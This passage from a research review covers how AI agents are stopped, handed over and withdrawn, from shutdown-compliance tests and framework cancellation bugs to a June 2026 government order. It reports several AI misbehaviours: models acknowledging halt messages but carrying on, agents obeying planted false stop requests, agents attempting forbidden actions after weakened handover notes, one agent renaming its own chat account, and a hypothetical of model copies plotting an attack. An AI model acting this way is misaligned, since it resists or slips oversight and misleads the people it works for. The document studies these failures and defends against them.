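Munirathinam also tested halt messages on agents that were checking the condition of a server. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, stopped in none of 40 trials. In half of those trials, the message appeared directly in the conversation, and the models always acknowledged it but continued. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of trials on the same task. In a separate experiment, software around the model ended the run as soon as a halt message appeared, and this worked in all 120 trials. An operator can therefore stop the model from taking further steps without its cooperation.

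Stopping too readily is also a problem. Biyani and colleagues placed 32 false stop requests per model in material the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. The models that obeyed genuine requests most readily were generally also the easiest to stop with false ones. A wrongful stop can cause harm, for instance by leaving a traveller with a flight but no hotel booking. The signature check should help, because a false request would fail it, but these tests covered only agents without it.

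Biyani and colleagues measured only the decision to stop. In their main tests, the models responded to recordings of earlier work, and the software blocked any command a model tried to issue. A model that chose to stop while a hotel booking was in progress would have received full marks. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that had persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would have received full marks too.

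### After the framework reports a cancellation

Once the model has stopped, or the framework has cancelled the run, the tool calls that are already running still have to end. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, set out four conditions that a user would naturally expect a framework to meet:

1. **Approval.** While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. **Rejection.** An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
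3. **Resuming.** When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
4. **Cancellation and time-outs.** Once the framework has reported that a run was cancelled or timed out, no further action from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect at its *commit point*, after which the tool can no longer revoke it by itself. For an email, this is when the tool hands the message over for delivery, not when it writes the draft.

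Khan tested six widely used frameworks with very small programs, each designed to reveal one kind of failure. The programs contained no language model, so the results didn't depend on a model's behavior. None of the frameworks met all the conditions that applied to it.

| Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| One action takes effect while a parallel one waits for approval | All five frameworks that can pause before an action |
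| An earlier action happens again when the run resumes | LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions |
| An action takes effect after the framework reports a cancellation | All six, though often only for some kinds of tool |
| An action takes effect after the program reports a time-out | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

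The approval failure happens because a pause stops only its own branch of the work. If the travel assistant needs permission to book the hotel, the framework holds the booking but not the email to the organiser. Even a faster user couldn't have prevented this, because the email goes out in the same step that starts the pause, before the framework returns control to the user.

Khan confirmed the timing with 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect while the workflow was paused, and none of the 694 later actions did.

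Whether a tool stops when the user cancels it depends on how the programmer wrote it. Some tools regularly return control to the framework while they wait, so the framework can interrupt them. Others run on a separate *thread*, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the rest of the program. Python has no simple way to force a thread to stop, so the framework stops waiting for it and shows the user the same cancellation message as if the tool had stopped. The thread keeps running and can still complete its action, such as booking a hotel.

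OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error if a programmer tries to set a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. This is sensible because the error prompts the programmer to look for another solution, when they might otherwise rely on a time limit that doesn't work.

It is less clear how often users would encounter the approval failure, because it requires a model to start several actions at once. Khan ran four models on three tasks chosen to bring this about, and an action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from zero for a DeepSeek model to 44 percent for GPT-4o. On an existing set of customer-service tasks, models usually took consequential actions one at a time. But when GPT-4o had to carry out two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, it started both at once in all 500 runs. Booking a hotel and emailing an organiser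 are also independent actions.

Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures from users of three frameworks. None of the reports describes an action taking effect while a person was deciding whether to approve it, perhaps because users rarely notice when this happens.

*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by one independent researcher, who also built the repair it recommends, so others still need to confirm the results. The failures it reports should be easy to check, because each test program is short and gives a yes-or-no result.

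### A gate for every action

Khan argues that a framework running actions in parallel has three choices during an approval pause. It can make the other actions wait, let them take effect too early, or check each one for permission just before it takes effect. His repair, called SoundGate, performs this check in a separate program outside the framework. Before its commit point, each tool sends the gate the identity of the run and a key that identifies the action. The gate then applies these rules in order:

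1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Suppose the hotel tool compares rooms for two seconds before it requests permission to book, and the user cancels after one second. The gate blocks the booking, even though the framework failed to stop the thread. It would also block the train purchase the next morning if the scheduled program used the same run identity. But if the hotel tool had requested permission after half a second, the gate would have let the booking through to the hotel and could not have recalled it.

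The gate is positioned similarly to the monitor in a Simplex architecture, but it only checks whether an action still has permission. For an email or a payment, this is much easier than predicting where the action will lead, as the monitor does.

In the 1,200 runs with live models, no action took effect during a pause when the gate was in use. The gate added about a millisecond to each action. Khan also tested the gate's logic intensively and found two bugs, even though the program has only five short rules. One of the bugs could have released the same action twice.

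The guarantee depends on *complete mediation*, the assumption that every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool's actions can bypass it. Khan addresses this by having the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time somebody uses it, which alerts the developer. Actions that work through shared files or memory need separate restrictions.

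If the gate fails, the tools must not act. This is the right default for bookings and payments, where a delay usually does less harm than an unauthorised action. It would be dangerous for a system that has to keep acting, such as one that balances a power grid, so this kind of gate is suitable only where doing nothing is safe.

### Undoing what has already happened

A gate can't help with the flight, because the assistant bought it before the user asked it to stop. Software often recovers from errors through *rollback*, which means returning to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the program's state. Rollback works well for a document that the assistant was editing, because the old version can replace the new one.

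Rolling the travel assistant back to a moment before it bought the flight would restore its memory and plan, but the airline would still have the booking and the money. The assistant would have no record of the ticket and might buy another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents restored from checkpoints can repeat completed actions, including payments. A duplicate check like SoundGate's helps only if the repeated action has the same key as the original. The model writes a new request each time, so a key based on the exact wording may not match. A key based on the purpose, such as "outbound flight for this trip", is more reliable.

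Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state alone would have fixed the problem in only 35. In 56, the cause was a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again. An AI model made these judgements, so the numbers are rough, but checkpoints alone seem to be a weak form of recovery.

*Compensation* is the alternative for actions outside the system's control. It offsets an earlier action with a second one, such as cancelling a booking. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a system that adds this to existing agents. It pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". The developer of the tool or the application can specify the pairing. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find a reversing tool.

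RAC records every tool call in a log. If a call fails, it retries when the problem looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it compensates for each completed action, using details such as the confirmation number from the original result. It works backwards through the log because later actions may depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car, RAC cancels the hotel first and then the flight.

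Perera and colleagues compared RAC with methods that rely on a language model to plan the recovery. On problems based on two existing benchmarks, they report that RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both running time and the amount of text the model had to process. These results don't show that every compensation leaves the user where they started. For instance, an airline may keep a cancellation fee.

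RAC starts its recovery process when a tool call fails, but a stop request could start it too. Suppose the agent has booked a flight, and the log still lists the hotel booking as unfinished when the stop request arrives. A rollback that runs immediately and covers only completed actions will cancel the flight but miss the hotel room, which the hotel confirms two or three seconds later. To avoid this, the recovery software would have to wait for every pending call to end or check with the hotel what it had booked.

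A user who stops an agent may not want its work undone. For example, a traveller might stop a booking assistant because it chose an overpriced hotel, but still need the flight it booked. Cancelling the flight automatically could mean buying it again at a higher price. After a stop request, it is usually better for the system to prevent further actions, list what has already happened and let the user choose what to undo. The user might not reply before a deadline, such as the end of free cancellation, so the system also needs a default for that case, as the meeting assistants in Electric Elves did.

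Some actions have no compensation that restores the earlier state. Once the assistant's mail server has passed on an email, copies are on other people's servers, and the sender has no general way to delete them. The assistant can send a correction, but the organiser may already have read the first email and ordered a taxi. Email services that offer to "undo" a message typically wait a few seconds before sending it, so the user can cancel it before its commit point.

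RAC handles this case badly because it assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. A rollback could therefore finish without reporting that the email had gone out. Perera and colleagues describe this as a simplifying assumption that may need more work. If people might have to stop a system, it is safer to treat an action with no known compensation as permanent until somebody shows otherwise. The assistant should also leave permanent actions until last. If it had waited for the hotel's confirmation before writing to the organiser, the stop request would have arrived before the email went out.

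### Stopping delegated and scheduled work

The train ticket is a different kind of pending effect, because the program that will buy it isn't part of the run that the user cancelled. Agents can also pass work to other agents, which may pass it on again. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a procedure called *coordinated shutdown* for stopping all of it. She wrote it for the environments in which developers test AI agents, but the steps make sense elsewhere too:

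1. While the agent works, the system records every task that it starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions each task uses. The agent can't change these records.
2. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes control of it before the agent stops.
3. The shutdown software disables anything that would start because the agent had stopped, such as a backup program that begins work when it no longer receives a regular signal.
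4. It stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, removes scheduled ones and revokes access.
5. An independent verifier checks whether any process, task or permission remains.

With such a record, the shutdown software would find the scheduled train purchase and cancel it that evening. It would also revoke the assistant's access to the payment card, in case another program still tried to use it.

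Revoking an agent's access can interfere with undoing what it has already done. If only the assistant's login can cancel the hotel booking, removing that login leaves the user with a room that nobody can easily cancel. A gate that blocks every further action from a cancelled run has the same effect, because it also blocks the hotel cancellation. The user or the recovery software therefore needs to have separate permission to clean up before the agent's access is revoked.

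Putting a replacement in place first also takes time, which may not be available in an emergency. Lu writes that verification shouldn't delay an urgent stop, but a service that people depend on still needs a replacement. The practical answer is to have the backup already running before anything goes wrong, as Simplex does. An agent that assigns ambulances needs this kind of backup, but a travel assistant doesn't.

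The shutdown software needs complete records of the tasks the agent has started. If an agent starts 50 tasks and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being left out, the chance that at least one is missing is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39 percent. If the operators suspect that the records are incomplete, they may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of catching everything. The verifier must also look at what is actually running, because if it only compared the cancelled tasks with the records, it would miss the same tasks that the shutdown software had missed.

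*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a design but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such a shutdown would leave something running. It acknowledges that a successful check confirms only the conditions the verifier examined, and that a shutdown can't necessarily undo effects on someone else's systems.

Some of the changes an agent leaves behind would not show up in a check for running programs. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that was supposed to ask a colleague for some information. It changed the name on its own account in the company's chat system to that colleague's, sent the question to the wrong person and waited for a reply until the run ended. Nothing was still running by then, but the account kept its false name. To find a change like this, the verifier would need a log of what the agent had altered or a copy of the earlier settings. Whoever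 took over the task would need to know about the change before writing to anyone.

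## Passing on half-finished work

Even when nothing is still running, whoever takes over a half-finished task has to find out what the AI system did, what it promised and what remains. The files and accounts it leaves behind often contain only part of this information. For example, a company's bank account shows that an invoice is paid, but not that the system promised the supplier a receipt by Friday. Whether the task can be handed over safely at that point can therefore depend on whether the person taking over knows about the promise.

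### What it costs to find out

KC and Budathoki measured this for programming work in *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026). They had one coding agent start fixing a bug, interrupted it, froze the files and gave them to a second agent. The second agent always received the same files and the same description of the bug. Only the information about the first agent's work varied, in four formats:

- Files only, with no account of the earlier work.
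- The full log of the first agent's commands, edits and results.
- A prose summary, which a model wrote from the log before the takeover.
- Structured notes with fixed fields. Software filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test result. A model wrote the rest, including what was still uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next.

The 75 bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, in the difficulty bands from 15 minutes to four hours. The model Qwen3.6-27B started work on each bug and was interrupted after its first edit to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Some runs never reached a failed test, so there were 181 interruptions in all. Qwen, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 each took over from every interruption in every format, for a total of 2,172 takeovers.

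KC and Budathoki measured effort in *events*, each of which is one action by the model or one result from a tool. The table gives the median number of events and the share of takeovers that ended with the bug fixed:

| Information | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46% fixed | 49 events, 43% fixed | 175 events, 34% fixed |
| Full log | 41 events, 52% fixed | 21 events, 49% fixed | 73 events, 49% fixed |
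| Prose summary | 53 events, 51% fixed | 33 events, 44% fixed | 123 events, 44% fixed |
| Structured notes | 55 events, 51% fixed | 39 events, 44% fixed | 125 events, 45% fixed |

Any account of the earlier work saved the successor effort and cut the total text it had to process by 42 to 63 percent, not counting the work of writing the notes. The effect on success was smaller. The full log helped all three models fix more bugs, but with Qwen and Gemma the gains from the two kinds of notes could be due to chance.

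In 61 of the interruptions, the first agent had already fixed the bug and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. Devstral spoiled the fix in 23 percent of these cases when given only the files, and in 2 to 7 percent when given any account of the earlier work. Successors did much worse when the bug was still unfixed. With only the files, they fixed it in 14 to 24 percent of cases, and the best format for each model raised this only to between 24 and 28 percent.

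Notes can also mislead. In one case, the structured notes left it unclear whether the first agent's change had passed its tests. The successor using those notes failed, while successors given the log or the summary fixed the problem. In another case, only the structured notes led to a fix, because they named the relevant test and recorded the first agent's doubts about its own repair. Some successors followed a predecessor's mistaken interpretation, even though their instructions told them to check the notes against the files.

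### The paid invoice and the missing receipt

Repeating a test wastes a little of a coding agent's time, but repeating a payment loses money. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The assistant finds the invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through before another model takes over. The new model will pay twice if it starts again, but if it sees the payment and reports the task as done, the receipt will never be sent.

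Deng and colleagues set three requirements for a continuation $\sigma$ that begins in the state $s$:

$$\text{Exec}(\sigma;s)\ \wedge\ \text{Preserve}(\sigma;F)\ \wedge\ \text{Complete}(\sigma;O).$$

*Exec* means the continuation can run from the task's current state. *Preserve* means it respects $F$, the choices the user has confirmed and the actions that have already taken effect. *Complete* means it does everything in $O$, the work that still has to be done. Paying again violates *Preserve*, and declaring success violates *Complete*. A plan to attach a receipt that nobody has downloaded would violate *Exec*.

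A successor's plan gives no sign of what it leaves out. If the plan is to check the payment and report success, each step is harmless, and a gate that examines one action at a time will let both through. The system that Deng and colleagues built therefore writes down what is owed before the successor proposes anything:

1. It compares the original request with the confirmed choices and the tools' own receipts. From these it writes a *contract*, which here records that INV-42 is paid and that the receipt still has to reach the supplier. Nobody can change the contract after this point.
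2. The successor plans all the remaining work. Where possible, it does so in a copy of the environment, so that it can try out steps without sending or paying anything.
3. A checker compares the whole plan with the contract. It rejects a plan that pays again, omits the receipt or depends on information that no earlier step supplies.
4. The system carries out the approved plan and counts an obligation as met only when a real tool returns evidence, such as a delivery status for the email.

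If a step fails after the plan has started to change things, the attempt ends. The system doesn't roll anything back, and any later attempt needs a new contract based on the new state.

Deng and colleagues tested this on five collections of simulated tasks, including customer service and office software. A cheap model started each task, and a stronger one took over in about 60 percent of them. GPT-5.4-mini followed by GPT-5.5 succeeded in 70.8 percent of tasks, compared with 69.6 percent for GPT-5.5 alone, and cost about a third as much. GPT-5.6 Luna followed by GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 70.8 percent, compared with 70.0 percent for Sol alone, at 22 percent of the cost. The method couldn't always make up for a poor start. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started and Sol took over, the success rate was five points lower than Sol's alone.

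For handover, the more useful comparison is between different ways of taking over from the same point. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5:

| How the stronger model took over | Success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a contract and a plan for all the remaining work | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the plan also checked before execution | 70.8% | $38.80 |

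GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in about 58.5 percent of tasks without help. Having a much stronger model take over directly halfway through barely improved on that rate.

The contract is the weak point of this approach. Deng and colleagues prove that a successful continuation satisfies the contract, but it satisfies the user's request only if the contract lists everything the user asked for. In a sample they audited, the contracts included 62 of the 68 lasting changes the tasks required. Later checks stopped four of the six omissions from doing damage, but in the other two cases the system reported success on unfinished work.

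### When a rule becomes a remark

A handover record can mention a restriction without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewer notes that security staff must approve the summary first and haven't done so. The handover note then calls the approval a formality, and the next agent tries to send the summary.

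Sun and colleagues gave agents in two different setups 64 handover notes, most of which had weakened a restriction in this way. The agents attempted the forbidden action in 85 percent of runs. The researchers then added four facts to each note: that the action was blocked, what had to happen first, who could settle it, and what to do in the meantime. With these additions, no agent attempted the action. In a related test, plainly labeling the action as blocked was enough to prevent attempts, but when only the missing approval was named, agents still attempted the action in 73 percent of runs.

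The 85 percent figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the tasks were invented and the agents' instructions made the note authoritative and let them proceed despite anything that was only a caveat. Still, the remedy takes little effort. A handover record should list forbidden actions separately, with the conditions for lifting each ban.

In one study, a model often failed to work out the current state of a task even when it had the full history of earlier work. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave GPT-5.4 different accounts of the same earlier work in 739 simulated tasks. It met every requirement in 43 percent of tasks with a prose summary, 52 percent with a structured record and 58 percent with the full history. The figure rose to 85 percent when the researchers told it the correct current state directly.

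The advantage of structured records is less certain than it appears from these numbers. All six models that Li and colleagues tested met every requirement more often with a structured record than with the latest part of the conversation. But when the researchers added a check on the status of an order, five of the six did worse with the structured record, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. In two of 114 runs, a successor repeated a change of address that the record listed as done. Payments and bookings therefore need a duplicate check like SoundGate's, even with a structured record.

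### Handover between doctors

Doctors hand over unfinished work at every change of shift, and hospitals have tested whether a fixed format helps. The best-known format, I-PASS, has five parts: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a restatement by the doctor taking over.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared nine hospitals before and after they introduced the programme, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after. The study had no randomly chosen control group, so other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the improvement. But unpreventable harm stayed almost the same, which counts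 against the later patients simply being less ill.

Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, ran a randomised trial of a different programme. Nine of 18 ward teams in a Vancouver hospital received a 45-minute lesson, a checklist, a rule for choosing which patients to hand over, and a fixed time and quiet place for the handover. These teams handed over 63 patients per 1,000 patient-nights, compared with 47 for the other teams. Errors affected 4.8 percent of the patients they handed over, compared with 4.1 percent for the other teams. Neither this difference nor the difference in deaths was statistically significant.

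The trial was inconclusive because it recorded only 20 errors. Its result is compatible with the programme halving the risk or nearly tripling it. The trained teams also held only about half of their handovers face to face.

A later study of I-PASS, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022), covered 32 hospitals and found that the share of spoken handovers with all five parts rose from 20 to 66 percent. Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, wrote that reported harm connected with handovers fell by 47 percent. This is weaker evidence than the 2014 result, because reports can also fall when staff report less, while the earlier researchers looked for errors themselves. Harvard Medical School names Starmer as one of the programme's two creators, so an independent trial would be valuable.

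Doctors don't always keep to the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) found that residents (doctors in specialist training) at one hospital stated how ill the patient was in only 13 percent of handovers, and further teaching didn't change this. The doctor taking over restated the plan in 25 percent of handovers before the teaching and 37 percent after. Better handovers don't always lead to a measurable benefit, either. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still better after 18 months, but found no significant difference in readmissions.

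Overall, the hospital evidence suggests that structured handover helps when combined with training, observation and continued effort. It gives little reason to expect that a form alone would help much.

### From AI successors to people

No published experiment seems to have had people take over an AI agent's half-finished office or programming work. The studies by KC and Budathoki, Deng and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used AI successors. Their most general finding probably applies to people too, since a programmer who receives only the changed files must also work out why they changed. Their findings about which format is best are much less likely to apply to people.

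A person taking over may not have time to read a full log. In *Handoff Debt*, the full log typically added about 80,000 characters to what the successor received at the start, while the structured notes added about 3,000. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, a person would need nearly an hour to read the log and about two minutes to read the notes, which is roughly how long a doctor takes to hand over one patient. The log gave the AI successors their largest savings, but for a person who has to act soon, it may be no better than no record at all.

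An AI successor can refer to the whole note at every step, but a person who reads 20 points before starting work will remember only some of them. This is a good reason to display forbidden actions next to the controls they apply to, such as putting a warning against paying INV-42 again on the payment screen.

A person who takes over many tasks at once also needs priorities. In the Vancouver hospital, one doctor looked after more than 100 patients overnight. Even the trained teams handed over only about 6% of patients each night. They used a rule to pick those who were waiting for test results, were in a high-dependency unit, had abnormal vital signs, had arrived in the last day or were dying. An agent that manages 100 invoices could use a similar rule and put first the payments still in progress, that day's deadlines and the cases it has just started.

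In both the I-PASS restatement and the plan check in *Do Not Restart*, the successor says what it intends to do before taking charge, so someone has a chance to notice an omission. Software could ask a human successor to list the next steps, then compare the list with the contract. This would be reasonable for someone taking over an invoice, but not for a pilot with seconds to act.

The *Handoff Debt* experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with people. Researchers could give programmers a sample of the 181 frozen states with different notes, time them and count their mistakes. Some of the notes should contain errors, because people may be better or worse than AI successors at doubting what they read.

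### When the record is wrong

If an AI system is replaced because it malfunctioned, its account of its work may also be wrong. It might record that it sent a receipt when the email failed, or leave out a payment that it shouldn't have made. The successor therefore needs records which the old system didn't write and couldn't change.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a handover record that consists mostly of references to facts in a separate store. Messages between agents can point to these facts but can't alter them. The agent taking over looks up the evidence, checks it again before relying on it and obtains its own permission to act. For example, it can't treat the fact that an engineering program finished without an error as proof that the design is sound.

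For the invoice, a short record could pair each entry with a place to check it:

| Part of the record | Entry | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The supplier needs the receipt by 5 p.m. | The supplier's email |
| Done | INV-42 is paid | The bank |
| Agreed | The user chose INV-42 | The user's messages |
| Still to do | Send the receipt and confirm that it arrived | The original request and the mail server's log |
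| Forbidden | Paying INV-42 again, unless the bank returns the money | The bank |
| Uncertain | Whether the supplier's address is current | The supplier |

A successor with little time should first check the entries in the record that could lead to an irreversible mistake. Before making any payment, for example, it should check the bank account rather than rely on the record. If it finds one false entry, it has reason to distrust the others and should check them all before continuing.

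Some facts have no independent record. For example, if the assistant promised a supplier something in an unrecorded phone call, the successor may have to ask the supplier about it.

Earlier decisions can also be wrong even when the record of them is accurate. The method in *Do Not Restart* preserves choices that the user has confirmed, but doesn't check whether they were good. This works when a cheap model passes a routine task to a stronger one. But if the user had confirmed a choice because the first assistant showed them a forged invoice, the contract would still require the successor to treat that choice as settled. After a malfunction, a person should be able to reopen confirmed choices, starting with any the user based on what the failed system told them.

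## Withdrawing a model by government order

When a company withdraws an AI model, everyone who uses it needs a replacement at the same time. This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its most capable Claude models.

Claude Fable 5 had been available to the public since 9 June, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic understood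 that the government issued the order because of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The government has not published the order, so Perez relies mainly on Anthropic's description of it.

Anthropic's statement doesn't mention a deadline. *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian news report from the-geek.ru, says the company had 90 minutes to comply, and an Axios headline cited by Perez gives the same figure.

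The order covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. These checks would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off its domestic users, but the company would have to collect more information about everyone.

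Anthropic complied but disputed the order. It said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Access returned in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
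| 1 July | Fable 5 starts to return worldwide |

Moon (2026) reports in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that about 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Kanchwala adds in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* that customers who used the models through cloud platforms waited longer. Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass. It also agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to a Politico report relayed by the-geek.ru.

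### One stop, many successors

The withdrawal affected users differently. Someone chatting with Fable could switch to another Claude model, because the order didn't affect the others. A company that had built Fable into a product could connect the product to a different model, but might not have tested one. A software agent halfway through a task might have had nothing to take over its work.

Withdrawing a model doesn't fully stop an agent, because the framework that carries out its tool calls usually runs on another firm's server. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the framework's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply. When the model stops responding, the framework may try again, switch to another model or give up, depending on how the customer set it up.

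Anthropic could therefore stop the model without knowing what state its customers' tasks were in. The statement includes an apology for the disruption but no information on how many tasks were interrupted or what happened to them.

Even a small risk per task can add up to a lot of harm. Suppose a model is working on two million tasks when it goes offline, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in serious harm. Any one customer might reasonably accept that risk, but the withdrawal would cause about 200 cases of serious harm.

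The June withdrawal was probably an easy case, because Fable had been public for only three days. Most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. If a withdrawal came after a year, the older model might be gone, and staff might have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

### Required fallbacks

Regulators could prepare for this by requiring a *safe fallback* for AI systems that people depend on. Each important use would have a tested plan for switching the system off quickly and continuing with something weaker but more trustworthy, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. Hospitals must keep backup power for a similar reason, but a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, whereas it is often unclear what could replace an AI system. Operators would also sometimes trigger an AI fallback on purpose.

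Suppose a company uses a model to watch its network for attacks, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack together. The developer notifies its customers and immediately redirects their requests to an older model, with instructions already adapted to it. The company also calls in security staff to watch the network. Once the developer has found and fixed the problem, the newer model is put back into use.

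Developers and customers would have to maintain this plan together. Only the developer can keep the older model running on its servers, but it may not know that a hospital uses the newer one to check doses of medicine. The hospital has to decide who will check the doses if the older model does it badly.

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of essential services when an AI system is interrupted, such as assessing which patients need urgent care, authorising payments or supplying water. Each sector would have its own rules for that minimum. Existing US rules on emergency planning in these sectors don't require organisations to be able to provide their services without AI.

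The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down AI systems after certain incidents. It also lists moving an operation to "a backup system or an earlier version" among the measures the Secretary should consider requiring. Congress has not passed the bill.

A fallback that nobody has tried may fail when people need it. A developer could first send 1 percent of real requests to the older model, then all of them for an hour, and measure how many tasks fail. Customers could practise working without any model. The hardest test is a withdrawal that affects everyone at once, because backup capacity can run out, as it did when Waymo's cars all needed help during a power cut. Suppose one supplier handles 40 percent of all requests to AI models, and two others handle 30 percent each and could each take on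 a tenth more than they do now. If the first supplier stops, the other two can absorb only 15 percent of its requests. Someone would have to decide in advance which users, such as ambulance services, come first.

The main argument for making fallbacks compulsory is that a company has little financial reason to count the harm a withdrawal does to other people. Suppose a company loses $100,000 a day without its model and expects one 19-day withdrawal every five years. Its average loss is $380,000 a year, so it should be willing to pay up to that much each year for a fallback that prevents the loss. If each day without the model also does $1 million of harm to other people, that adds an average of $3.8 million a year.

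Fallbacks would also help to meet Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, because stopping a dangerous system would do less harm.

An older model from the same developer is not always a safe fallback. It may have the same flaw as the newer one, particularly if the developer trained both in similar ways, and a government order could cover all of the developer's models. For the most important services, the fallback should probably come from another supplier or not use AI at all.

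### Shutting down in sequence

Switching requests to another model can take seconds, but operators have to make a chemical plant or refinery safe step by step because it contains hot, pressurised or reacting material. If they don't respond correctly to an alarm and a measurement crosses a set limit, an automatic system of sensors and valves takes over. Relief valves and physical barriers provide further protection. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

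Under US workplace safety law, a court that orders a dangerous operation to stop can't shut out the people needed to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner". By contrast, Anthropic says the order it received immediately barred foreign employees from the models. It is unclear whether any of them were needed for the withdrawal, but an order like this could exclude the engineers who know how to withdraw a model safely.

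The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first. For users, the withdrawal of Fable resembled an immediate power cut. In a controlled stop, the developer could first refuse new tasks, then give running agents a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point, and only then switch the model off. Most of this would fit into 90 minutes. However, anyone misusing the model would also have those extra minutes.

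An immediate ban can still let work in progress end safely. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft immediately in March 2019, but allowed those already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing". An order to withdraw an AI model could include a similar exception for tasks that would be dangerous to interrupt. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again.

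A planned shutdown sequence doesn't help if nobody realises it should begin. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure, but the staff blamed a familiar condensation problem. The cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. Attackers can also target automatic shutdown systems. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because the malware had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

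### What counts as a safe state

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must build this in, and the organisation that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it. No public authority has the power to use the stop procedure itself. The Act doesn't define "safe state" or specify who may order a stop, what evidence they need or who may restart the system afterwards.

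The duty isn't yet in force. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

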